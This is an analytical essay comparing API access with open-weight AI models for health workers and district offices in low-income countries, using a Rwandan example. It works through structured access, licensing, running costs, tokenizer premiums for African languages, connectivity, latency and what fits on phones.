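# API Access or Open Weights for AI in Low-Income Countries: Reach and Safety

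## API access, open weights and the choice in low-income countries

Companies offer AI language models in two main ways. A developer can provide API access, keeping the model on its own servers and answering requests sent over the internet, so it can monitor how people use the model and block users. Or it can release the model with open weights, as a file that anyone can download, run and change. The choice affects who can use the technology in poor countries and what anyone can do about misuse.

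Suppose the health office of a rural district in Rwanda wants a model to answer questions from its community health workers, who are the first point of contact for patients in their villages. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon and colleagues, 2025) describes their job as triage, diagnosis and basic treatment for a limited number of common conditions. The workers have little formal clinical training and follow a national decision procedure. A phone app had brought that procedure to 1,500 of them by December 2024, but the app still uses a fixed decision tree, which may fail patients whose symptoms do not fit it. A language model could answer the workers' questions about those patients. The office might also use a model for its own work. Last Mile Health's *AI in service of community health* (2026) lists fragmented data, slow detection of trends and heavy planning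 loads among district-level problems.

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts and put nearly all of them to five models. Three of the models (Google's Gemini 2 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini) are closed, so outsiders cannot download them. DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is free to download, but the researchers used it over the internet. Only Meditron-70B, a medical model, was managed locally. Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan technology company, hosted it on two rented graphics processors in Google's cloud. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, so a choice that suits one district may have to work at that scale.

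Can a model that stays on its developer's servers help these workers as much as one that people can download? If not, how much harm does publishing downloadable models make possible, in Rwanda or elsewhere?

### Weights, APIs and safeguards

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers (often many billions) learned in training. To run it, a computer loads the weights into memory and splits the incoming text into tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. It then calculates a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do this without the developer's help. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as past questions from health workers.

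An API (application programming interface) spares the user all of that by letting software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. The health worker's phone only has to send the question and display the reply. The owner of the server does the computing, usually charges by the token, and can see the requests.

Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. This safety training is stored in the weights, so people who download the model get it too, and people who can change the weights can remove it. A model whose refusals have been deliberately removed is called an uncensored model. Other safeguards are separate from the weights. A provider can filter requests and answers, sometimes with a guard model (a separate model that checks text for harmful content), and it can monitor accounts and ban users. One safeguard may catch what another misses, and the November 2025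 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this layering "defence-in-depth". People who download the weights have to add any safeguards beyond the safety training themselves.

### The argument for structured access

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, set out the standard case for keeping models on servers in *Structured Access* (2022). He starts from the fact that a file of weights is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard lets someone into certain rooms without giving them the building.

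Shevlane thinks that publishing only some of the information about a model is a poor way to control its use, because anyone with enough information to run the model can use it for good or harm. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. Because they worried about offensive output, they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and could use the model without restriction. Published information also can't be taken back, and recipients can pass it on.

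A developer that wants structured access therefore has to restrict both how people use the system and whether they can modify or reproduce it. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software, while others are procedural. In Shevlane's example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medicine from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Restrictions on modification and reproduction are also needed because a user who can retrain the model, or rebuild it from published code and data, can remove the use controls.

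Both restrictions are easier to enforce on a server. Shevlane lists some technical defences for software on the user's own machine, such as encrypting the weights so that they work only with a secret key, or designing the model to break when someone alters it. But the developer still cannot see what the user is doing, and Shevlane considers this approach "an uphill struggle". When the model runs on a server, the user has no copy to alter, and the developer can set quotas, treat different kinds of user differently, change the rules later, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. For example, OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 generally allowed some uses, forbade others, such as spam, and required case-by-case review for others.

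This may not fully apply to the health office, because Shevlane was writing about preventing harm and largely assumed that users could reach the server. He made an exception for cases like self-driving cars, which cannot count on a strong connection. A health worker in a village without a signal is in much the same position.

He also took up the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. He answers that downloading a model gives each user the freedom to use it but no power over how others use it, and that wide availability need not favour the weak. Handcuffs, for example, are easy to buy but mostly help the police. He argues that people who want a say over the technology should put the developer's decisions under regulators or independent bodies. This seems right about power in general, but it helps the district office less. The office may want exactly the freedom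 to keep a service running when a foreign company changes its terms, and outside oversight would protect the office only if the overseers gave weight to Rwandan interests.

The argument has also lost some force since 2022, because it is strongest when no comparable model can be downloaded. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, estimated that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). On these estimates, holding back one model delays wide access to its capabilities by months. This explains the interest in marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.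 Bengio and colleagues warn that this measure has a weakness, because a series of releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk can add up to a large increase.

### Levels of access

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to AI models, from total secrecy to total openness. Newer models have since replaced several of their examples.

| Level of access | What a user can do | Example |
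|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to specific needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
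| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Download all three, within the limits of a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Download all three and use them freely | OLMo (Ai2) |

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) classes OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, as fully open source.

Training data does not normally come with the models in the bottom three rows, though people often call them all "open source" and assume that it does. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the term implies nothing about training data or training code, as *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) explains. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that few firms publish their full training data. Meta releases its Llama models under restrictive licence conditions, with code for running them but not for training them. So the health office could download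 Llama and fine-tune it, but would have to test it to find out how much Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, the training data contained, and whether it included any Rwandan treatment guidelines.

### Three routes to a working model

The levels describe what a developer releases. They do not settle how the health office gets its answers, because once the weights are public, other companies can run the model too. Licences frequently permit this, often without a fee. The office therefore has three routes:

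- **A closed model through its developer's API.** This is structured access in Shevlane's sense. The developer sets the rules and can end the service.
- **A hosted open-weight model.** A company, which may or may not be the developer, runs an open-weight model on its servers and sells access through an API.
- **A local model.** The model runs on hardware that the user or a local institution controls, such as a phone, a laptop or a server in the district hospital.

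Hosted open-weight models don't fit neatly into the usual choice between "API" and "open". For the health worker, using one is just like using a closed model, because it needs a connection and the host can filter requests and block accounts. The office has more options than with a closed model. If the host raises its price or shuts down, another company may offer the same weights, or the office can try to run them itself. But banning an abusive customer provides less protection than it would with a closed model, because the customer can still download the weights.

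*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also rejects the two-way framing, but it is about when and how developers should release advanced models, and it found no commonly adopted standards for this. A developer's decision to release weights affects the whole world and can't be reversed, because people keep the copies they have saved even if websites delete theirs. The health office is making a separate decision that affects only one district and that it can reverse next year. Choosing DeepSeek R1 does not make the model more available to criminals, since its weights are already public.

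The safety risk of both the hosted and the local route therefore arises mainly at release. A benefit to poor users counts in favour of release only if a closed model could not have provided it. Bengio and colleagues argue that without open weights, communities in low-resource regions risk being excluded from AI's benefits, partly because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and partly because local developers can adapt open weights to neglected languages. The cost of training is a weaker reason than it looks, since an API also spares its users that cost. Adaptation to neglected languages is a stronger reason, though some closed models also allow fine-tuning.

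Some arrangements fall between API access and running a model locally. Digital Umuganda controlled its copy of Meditron-70B and could have altered it, as with a local model, but the model ran on Google's processors and Digital Umuganda needed an internet connection to use it.

### Release is not the same as access

Publishing a model does not ensure that people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, whether the parts of a system are available, from access, whether people can use them. First author Irene Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, but the distinction challenges simple arguments for openness as much as it supports openness. The paper divides access into three axes.

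Resourcing covers hardware and running costs. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they fill 810 gigabytes of memory, which requires eleven of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 processors. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits at some cost in quality, reduces the minimum to eight processors at 8 bits, but that is still about $200,000 of hardware at early 2025 prices. A model with 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer. The health office could therefore download the largest open-weight models but could not use them unless somebody else hosted them.

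Technical usability is whether people can operate a model. With open weights, someone has to set up the software, build an interface and keep it all running, whereas an API provider does most of that work. Technical usability also covers speed and rules that exclude users in certain countries.

Utility is whether the model does anything useful for these people, for instance in their language. Solaiman and colleagues compared the documentation of four leading models of early 2025, two open-weight and two closed. None of the four lists of languages included Kinyarwanda. Such lists are weak evidence, so a trial is better. In the Rwandan study, GPT-4o gave usable answers in Kinyarwanda but Meditron-70B did not, although its weights were free and Digital Umuganda had it running.

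The same three axes apply to misuse. An easy interface helps unskilled offenders as well as nurses, whether the model is open or closed, and high running costs discourage both groups. Small, capable, easily installed models therefore involve a trade-off, because clinics without a reliable connection need them, but their use is also the hardest for anyone to monitor.

### Which countries count as low-income

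The World Bank classifies economies by gross national income per person. Its *FY27 Updated Country Income Classification for Analytical Purposes* (2026) defines low-income economies as those with up to $1,175 a year and lower-middle-income economies as those with $1,176 to $4,635, effective 1 July 2026. Low-income economies now make up 11% of the 218 that the Bank classifies, down from 30% in 1987, and most are in sub-Saharan Africa. The previous year's low-income list included Rwanda, Malawi, Uganda, Mozambique, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Afghanistan and Yemen, and only Togo has moved up from that list since. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) attributes Togo's move mainly to a census that cut the population estimate by 11.7%, which raised income per person on paper. The low-income threshold is therefore a useful convention but a poor guide to what an individual clinic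 can afford.

Many of the cases cited in discussions of AI for the poor come from Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana, India, Bangladesh and Pakistan, which are all lower-middle-income countries. For example, PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a toll-free voice line that lets rural health workers ask a language model questions by phone. Examples from low-income countries are scarcer. iAfrica reports one from Malawi, where community health volunteers in the Dowa district use a chatbot in English and Chichewa that the company Dimagi built into its CommCare app.

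A poor community in Nigeria or India may closely resemble one in Malawi, and "low-income setting" can reasonably cover both, as long as the writer specifies which is meant. A Nigerian trial's findings on the quality of a model's medical advice probably apply fairly well to Malawi where the language is the same. Findings about cost and connectivity apply less well because they depend on national networks and budgets.

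## What each route costs

Companies that sell API access usually charge one price per million input tokens (everything the customer's software sends) and a higher price per million output tokens (what the model writes back). The health office's monthly bill would be:

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

In a month when nobody asks anything, the bill is zero. A local server costs money even then, because the office has to buy the machine, pay someone to look after it and repair it when it breaks. Only the electricity depends on use. The monthly cost is:

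purchase price ÷ months of service + staff + repairs + electricity

To compare the two, let F be the server's fixed monthly cost, v its electricity cost per million tokens, p the average API price per million tokens, and N the monthly volume in millions of tokens. The API costs pN and the server costs F + vN. Setting these equal gives the break-even volume:

N = F ÷ (p − v)

The server is cheaper above this volume, provided it can process that many tokens. If p is no higher than v, the server is not cheaper at any volume.

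### An example with 500 health workers

Suppose the office has 500 health workers who each have 20 exchanges a day with a model. Assume that each exchange uses 1,000 input tokens (instructions, a passage from the treatment guidelines and the question) and 500 output tokens. That makes 15 million tokens a day, or 450 million in 30 days.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for a leading closed model. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap closed model from OpenAI, has cost $0.10 and $0.50 since 22 September, according to the computing vendor Yotta Labs (2026). Yotta's figures for the larger GPT-6 Sol, $2 and $10, match OpenAI's listed rates, so its Luna figures are probably right too. For hosted open-weight models, *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) used June 2026 prices of $0.11 and $0.34 for Meta's Llama 4, and $0.39 and $0.97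 for Google's Gemma 4.

Estimating the cost of the local server takes more assumptions. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card that cost about $2,000 in September 2025, can run a model with around 30 billion weights at up to 200 tokens a second. If questions arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, the office needs about 520 tokens a second, which takes three cards. This estimate assumes that each card lasts three years and costs $4,000, including its share of the computer and a backup battery. It also assumes that repairs cost 10% of that price each year and that a part-time technician costs $500 a month. The fixed cost is then $933 a month. Electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour adds about $0.12 per million tokens. The staff, repair and battery figures are only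 illustrations, so the total could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Option | 450 million tokens a month | 45 million | 1,350 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed model (Claude Fable 5.2) | $8,400 | $840 | $25,200 |
| Cheap closed model (GPT-6 Luna) | $105 | $11 | $315 |
| Hosted open-weight model (Llama 4) | $84 | $8 | $252 |
| Hosted open-weight model (Gemma 4) | $263 | $26 | $788 |
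| Local server | $987 | $939 | $1,818 |

The local server breaks even with Fable 5.2 at about 50 million tokens a month, a ninth of the office's volume. It would break even with GPT-6 Luna at about 8.2 billion, but its three cards could process only about 1.6 billion, even running day and night. Adding cards would raise the fixed cost and therefore the break-even point.

This result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. Software that handles many requests at once could get more out of each card. But even if one card could carry the whole load and the technician worked for free, the hardware and repairs would cost $144 a month, which is still more than Luna costs.

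For this office, choosing between a leading model and a cheap one affects the bill much more than choosing between open and closed. Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as Luna, while Luna and hosted Llama 4 differ by $21 a month. For all of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers, Luna would cost about $12,600 a month and Fable 5.2 about $1 million. The local server in the example runs a much smaller model than Fable 5.2, so its cost advantage matters only if that smaller model is good enough for the work.

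Prices also vary widely among cheap closed models. In July 2026 the software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic's cheapest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. At that price the office would pay $1,050 a month, slightly more than for its own server.

### Idle hardware

The middle column of figures shows the costs if the health workers ask only a tenth as many questions. The API bills fall by 90%, but the server's total cost barely changes, so its cost per million tokens rises from about $2 to $21. At this volume, even Fable 5.2 is cheaper than the server.

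Pan and colleagues calculated that a local server running small models on a single RTX 5090 pays for itself in 0.3 to 3 months, depending on which closed model it replaces. Their calculation assumes that the card is busy throughout the working day, which means roughly 95 to 127 million tokens a month, and it leaves out staff and maintenance. Yet they recommend such models to firms that process fewer than 10 million tokens a month. At 10 million tokens a month, a card that replaces OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2025 prices saves about $70 a month and pays for itself in about 29 months, compared with their figure of just over two months for the same card at full capacity.

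Price changes have affected the result even more. If the same calculation uses GPT-6 Luna instead of GPT-5, the card takes about five years at full capacity to pay for itself.

Health workers mostly ask questions during the day, so the office has to buy enough cards for the busiest hour and leave them idle at night. A company that hosts a model for customers in many time zones can keep its processors much busier, which is probably one reason it can sell tokens for less than a district would pay to produce them.

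### Languages that need more tokens

The example assumes 1,500 tokens per exchange, but the same exchange takes more tokens in most African and Asian languages because of how developers build tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The usual method starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large body of text, merges them into a new token, and repeats. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "she shakes shoes", in which the first merge joins "s" and "h". After 100,000 or more merges, many common English words have become single tokens, because English dominates the text. Words from languages that rarely appear there remain in fragments, and a single character of some scripts can take several tokens.

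Researchers measure this penalty by dividing the token count of a translated text by that of its English version. Câmara (2026) recounts in *Inherited Weights* that in 2023 Petrov and colleagues found ratios of up to 15, and Ahia and colleagues connected the ratios to the price of commercial APIs. Tokenizers have since improved, but unevenly. For Bengali, Churchill and Skiena measured a ratio of 9.7 with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, 5.9 with that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 1.7 with that of GPT-4o. For Amharic, the GPT-4o ratio was still 5.9.

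Câmara counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Câmara's company develops language models and has an interest in finding fault with existing tokenizers, but the tokenizers tested are public and other researchers have found similar ratios. The table gives some of the results, with English as 1.

| Language | OpenAI (GPT-4o) | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) |
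|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.42 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1.47 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Hindi | 1.53 | 2.97 | 5.15 |
| Bengali | 1.69 | 2.09 | 5.32 |
| Hausa | 2.15 | 2.85 | 2.86 |
| Yoruba | 3.14 | 4.49 | 4.24 |
| Amharic | 6.76 | 7.69 | 3.83 |

These tokenizers date from 2024 but are not obsolete. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 family uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, and that DeepSeek V4 gave the same token counts as V3 on the texts tested.

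In most rows the closed model has the lowest ratio. Roy, Roy and Patel found the same pattern for 120 pieces of programming help in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026). Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer but 4.5 times as many with Qwen 2.5's. They conclude that learners who run an open-weight model offline avoid API bills but need more memory and wait longer for responses.

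But only some open-weight models have this problem. On Hindi news text, Serval measured a ratio of 1.34 for Google's open-weight Gemma 3, 1.61 for OpenAI and 4.56 for Qwen3. For Amharic, Somide found that Gemma 4 needs about a third as many tokens as OpenAI's tokenizer.

Somide's headline ratios can mislead because they compare tokens per word, and a word carries more meaning in some languages than in others. Kinyarwanda often uses one long word where English uses several. This is probably why Somide's ratio for Kinyarwanda with OpenAI's tokenizer is 1.88, well above Câmara's 1.47, though the two studies also used different texts. For Yoruba, the bias seems to lower Somide's ratio, which is 1.85 compared with Câmara's 3.14. Comparisons between tokenizers within one language, such as the Amharic one, avoid this problem.

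The last column of the cost table shows the example's cost with three times as many tokens. That multiple is high, close to the one for Yoruba with OpenAI's tokenizer or Hindi with DeepSeek's. For an office working in Kinyarwanda, Luna's cost would rise from $105 to about $154, or less if the instructions and guidelines stayed in English.

Tripling the tokens adds $210 to Luna's bill, $16,800 to Fable 5.2's, and about $830 to the cost of the local server. The computer repeats its calculation for every token, so three times the tokens takes roughly three times the computing. The office would need eight cards instead of three to answer at the same speed, or its health workers would wait about three times as long for each reply. The local cost stays below triple only because eight cards, like three, need just one technician.

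In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that doubling the tokens quadruples the cost of training a model, because a step called attention relates every token to every other. But as Serval points out, attention is only part of the total computing. It is usually a small part in exchanges of a few thousand tokens, so a tripling of the cost is the better estimate for the health office.

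Tokenizers also differ in how they split English, which makes prices per token hard to compare between companies. Serval found that the tokenizer of Anthropic's fifth-generation models, including Fable 5.1, split an English text into 84,000 tokens, while others split it into 52,000 to 54,000. If Fable 5.2 uses the same tokenizer, and the 1,500 tokens per exchange were counted with another company's, Fable 5.2 would cost the office about $13,000 a month instead of $8,400. An office can compare offers by running the same hundred questions through each service and comparing the bills.

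### Where the processors are, and who can afford them

Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are very unevenly spread. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that public cloud companies had data centre regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 GPU regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The researchers call countries with chips suited to training models the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to running finished models the "Compute South", and those with no GPU regions the "Compute Desert".

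Living in the Compute Desert makes little difference to the price of an API, because the request travels to a GPU elsewhere. It matters more to people who want to rent processors in their own country, or want a local company to do it for them, because they may have to import the hardware.

Imported hardware is expensive relative to incomes, more so than some published figures imply. A Brookings essay on open-access AI in Africa repeats another report's estimate that an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, cost 22% of GDP per person in South Africa, 75% in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. These percentages look far too low. Pan and colleagues put the price of an A100 at $15,000, which would be 22% of income per person only if South Africa's income were about $68,000 per person. Kenya is a lower-middle-income country, so by the World Bank's current definition its annual income per person is at most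 $4,635, and 75% of that is less than $3,500. (The Bank uses gross national income, but the difference from GDP is too small to matter here.) At $15,000, an A100 costs at least 3.2 times the annual income per person in any lower-middle-income country and at least 12.8 times in any low-income one. A misplaced decimal point may explain the low percentages.

Even the $2,000 RTX 5090 costs at least 1.7 times the average annual income in a low-income country. An institution can spread this cost across its staff, and the three cards in the example come to $12 per health worker. The price mainly shuts out individual developers and students, whose work a district might later depend on. Brookings cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for machine-learning competitions, in which 1% had a GPU on their premises and 4% paid for one in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops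 or free cloud tools with awkward limits.

### Free plans, dollars and bank cards

An individual health worker may pay nothing. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, as available to free users of two OpenAI products and to subscribers of the low-cost Go plan. API customers pay $2 and $12 per million tokens for the same model. Anthropic reserves Fable 5.2 for paying subscribers.

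The company subsidizes a free or discounted plan and can limit or end it. Such a plan also suits an individual better than a health service, which cannot easily build a free chat account into its own app, make it follow the national treatment guidelines or check the answers it gives to 500 workers. To do those things, the health service needs an API or its own copy of a model.

An API account normally requires a bank card that works for international payments. This is a minor obstacle for a ministry or large charity, which can pay for everyone at once, but a serious one for a student or a small company whose customers pay by mobile money. Open weights can help because a local company can host a model without the developer's permission and charge in local currency. That company may still have to pay in dollars if it rents processors from a foreign cloud.

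Billing in dollars also exposes customers to changes in exchange rates. Somide notes that the Nigerian naira fell from about 900 per dollar in January 2024 to 1,360 in June 2026, which would have raised the naira cost of a fixed dollar charge by 51%. The price of an imported server also depends on the dollar, but the buyer pays most of it once, so a local server gives some protection against a falling currency.

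### Falling prices

The price of using AI models has fallen so far that poor countries no longer need open weights to afford ordinary use of a cheap model. People often argue that these countries cannot afford the alternatives to open weights. CSIS's *An Open Door*, for example, argues that adapting an open model spares a country the steep cost of building computing capacity and training its own, but it gives no prices for using models.

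Gomes cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Both estimates are for a fixed level of quality. The best models have not become cheap in the same way, and Yotta Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026 at twice the price of OpenAI's previous flagship.

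Falling prices also make it risky to buy a server. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, three weeks after launching it, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported. At the launch price, API access for the 500 health workers would have cost about $1,200 a month, so a server at $987 a month would have looked like a sensible purchase. API access would then have fallen to $240 a month after the cut and $105 with GPT-6 Luna in September, while the office still had almost three years of server payments left.

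Open weights may still be part of the reason Luna is cheap. OpenAI attributes the July cut to more efficient systems, but Axios adds that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Any company can host an open-weight model, so no single seller can charge much more than it costs to run, and closed models of similar quality have to compete with that price. If this competition is a large part of the reason, the health office benefits from open weights even if it never downloads any.

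## Weak connections, delay and running models offline

A health worker who can't get online can't use an API, however cheap it is. ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, estimates that 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income ones. ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025) put rural internet use in low-income countries at 14%, little more than a third of the urban rate. The 2025 edition's overall figure for these countries was 23%. The rise to 32% in a year probably comes partly from revised data, so the 14% rural figure may also be too low.

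### Why people are offline

Some people have no signal, some can't afford to get online, and some have a service that keeps failing. Each group needs a different remedy.

In Africa the first group is fairly small. *GSMA Digital Africa Index 2026* (Baburajan, 2026), from the mobile operators' trade association, reports that at the end of 2025 about 8% of Africans lived outside mobile broadband coverage, 28% used mobile internet on their own device, and 64% had coverage but did not use it. The coverage gap was 5% in Eastern Africa and 24% in Central Africa. The gap is wider in the poorest rural areas, and ITU's *Facts and Figures* (2024) put it at nearly 30% of rural people in low-income countries. People without coverage need a new mast, a satellite link or a model that runs offline.

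Baburajan reports that about 70% of the 64% own no mobile device, which comes to roughly 45% of all Africans. According to GSMA (2026), an entry-level internet phone costs the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa 76% of their average monthly income. A lack of digital skills is the next biggest barrier. GSMA's members profit when more people go online, but the phone prices are easy to check. Subsidies and instalment plans help people without phones most directly. Rwanda's Connect Rwanda 2.0 programme distributed more than 100,000 devices in three months, and Kenya's Safaricom has financed over 2 million smartphones, with payments starting at about $0.15 a day.

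Mobile data is expensive too. According to ITU's 2026 figures, the median price of a mobile data package is 6.1% of average income in the least developed countries, a UN category that overlaps with the World Bank's low-income group. The international target is 2%. ITU (2025) found that in nine out of ten low-income countries, 5 gigabytes a month cost more than 10% of average income. For the poorest 40% of earners, it cost about 20% of their income.

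But text uses very little data. The exchange assumed for the health office, 1,000 tokens in and 500 out, is about 6,000 characters of English, or 6 kilobytes. A health worker with 20 exchanges a day would use 3.6 megabytes a month. At the top of the World Bank's low-income range, 10% of a month's income is about $10, which puts the price of a gigabyte at $2 and the month's exchanges at less than one cent. Encryption and connection set-up add to the traffic, and small data bundles cost more per gigabyte, but the total is still only a few cents, so the price of the phone matters far more.

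### Electricity

The third group has a working phone and a signal only some of the time, often because the phone or the mast has no electricity. The World Bank (2026) and four other agencies counted 655 million people without electricity in 2024, more than 560 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. *Rekordmange fikk strøm i Afrika* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports a higher count from the International Energy Agency, 720 million in 2025, even after a fall of 15 million that year. The two counts must define access differently.

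Both leave out people whose electricity supply is unreliable. Afrobarometer, which interviewed 53,444 people in 39 African countries, found that 44% had electricity that worked most or all of the time. The share was 65% in cities and 24% in rural areas. In Ethiopia, 43% of people had a grid connection in 2023 but only 26% had a reliable supply, according to Capital Ethiopia's *Rural Ethiopia still left in the dark as reliable electricity lags* (2026).

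When service is interrupted, an app can store a question and send it once the connection returns, which is soon enough for a question about next week's vaccination round. For urgent cases, such as a child with a fever and fast breathing, the phone needs something that works offline, even if it is only the old decision tree.

### Where the wait comes from

People often argue that models should run nearby because distant servers respond slowly. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) attributes "severe latency problems" to Africa's reliance on data centres in Europe and the United States. For text, this seems overstated. The wait for a complete answer has four parts:

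wait = network travel + queueing + input tokens ÷ reading speed + output tokens ÷ writing speed

A model reads a prompt much faster than it writes a reply because the computer can process all the prompt's tokens together. When writing, the computer must fetch essentially all the weights from memory again for each token (some models use only a portion), so memory speed limits writing speed. If a phone's memory delivers 16 gigabytes a second and the model takes up 2 gigabytes, the phone can write at most 8 tokens a second.

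The table compares such a phone with a server that writes 60 tokens a second, using a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer. The reading speeds and the queue are rough assumptions.

| Part of the wait | Server on another continent | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Network travel | 0.3 seconds | none |
| Queueing | 0.5 seconds | none |
| Reading the prompt | 0.3 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Writing the answer | 5 seconds | 38 seconds |
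| Total | about 6 seconds | about 48 seconds |

Moving the server next door would save 0.3 seconds out of six. That is consistent with *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* (2025), which measured network delays to hosted language models of tens to hundreds of milliseconds, depending on the provider and the user's location. Even when *PlanetServe* (2025) sent requests through data centres in five regions across North America, Asia, Europe and South America, the trip took only 0.9 seconds. Those computers had better connections than a phone on a crowded rural mast, but the mobile network would have to add more than 40 seconds before the phone in the table could produce an answer sooner than the hosted model.

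The phone's slowness is easier to tolerate if the app shows the words as the model writes them. The phone produces eight tokens a second, which is a little faster than most people read English. But in a language that needs three times as many tokens, the same answer takes nearly two minutes on the phone and 15 seconds on the server.

Satellite links have also improved. *Investigating Web Content Delivery Performance over Starlink* (2025) compared delays before and after Starlink, the satellite internet company, changed the ground stations that serve African users in January and April 2025. Delays roughly halved in most of the countries, to levels comparable with North America and Europe. The paper measured delays only as far as the servers of Cloudflare, which keeps copies of websites in 25 African countries, and a request to a model would usually travel further. Cost is probably the bigger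 obstacle. ITU (2025) reports that a fixed broadband subscription, where one is available, costs more than a quarter of average income in a low-income country, so a shared connection at a health post is more realistic than one in every home.

### Why speech is harder

In conversation, people usually reply within a fraction of a second, so a pause of several seconds feels like a fault on the line. A spoken service also has more steps than a text service. It must send the recording to the server, turn it into text, run the model, turn the answer into speech and send that back. It can start speaking once the first sentence is ready, which may take the server only a third of a second to generate, so a network delay of 0.3 seconds is a large part of the wait.

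*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that a group of farm-advice services all struggled to keep spoken replies consistently under five seconds. One team cut its average delay by a factor of 25, to just under 10 seconds, which implies an initial delay of around four minutes. The reduction came from moving to models hosted in the same country, which was mainly possible in India, and sending smaller audio files.

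The size of the recordings might explain a four-minute delay, which is too long for distance alone to cause. An uncompressed 30-second question, recorded at a common quality for speech recognition, is about 960 kilobytes. It takes two minutes to send on a poor connection that uploads 64 kilobits a second. Compressed to 16 kilobits per second of speech, it takes under eight seconds. These figures are only an illustration, and the paper doesn't establish which part of these systems causes most of the delay. But an office that wants a voice service should compress its audio before it pays for a local data centre.

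The same paper suggests that running models on users' own devices would be the most thorough fix for network delay. It would remove that delay, but on the phone in the table the model would need 10 seconds to process the prompt before producing any output. A small speech recognition model on the phone makes more sense, because the phone then has to send only text.

### What fits on a phone

The memory that a model's weights need is:

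bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 4 billion weights at 4 bits each therefore needs 2 billion bytes, or 2 gigabytes.

| Number of weights | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |

The phone also needs memory for its operating system, other apps and the conversation. A 2-gigabyte model fits comfortably on a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory but is a very tight fit on one with 4, where a model with 1 billion weights is more realistic.

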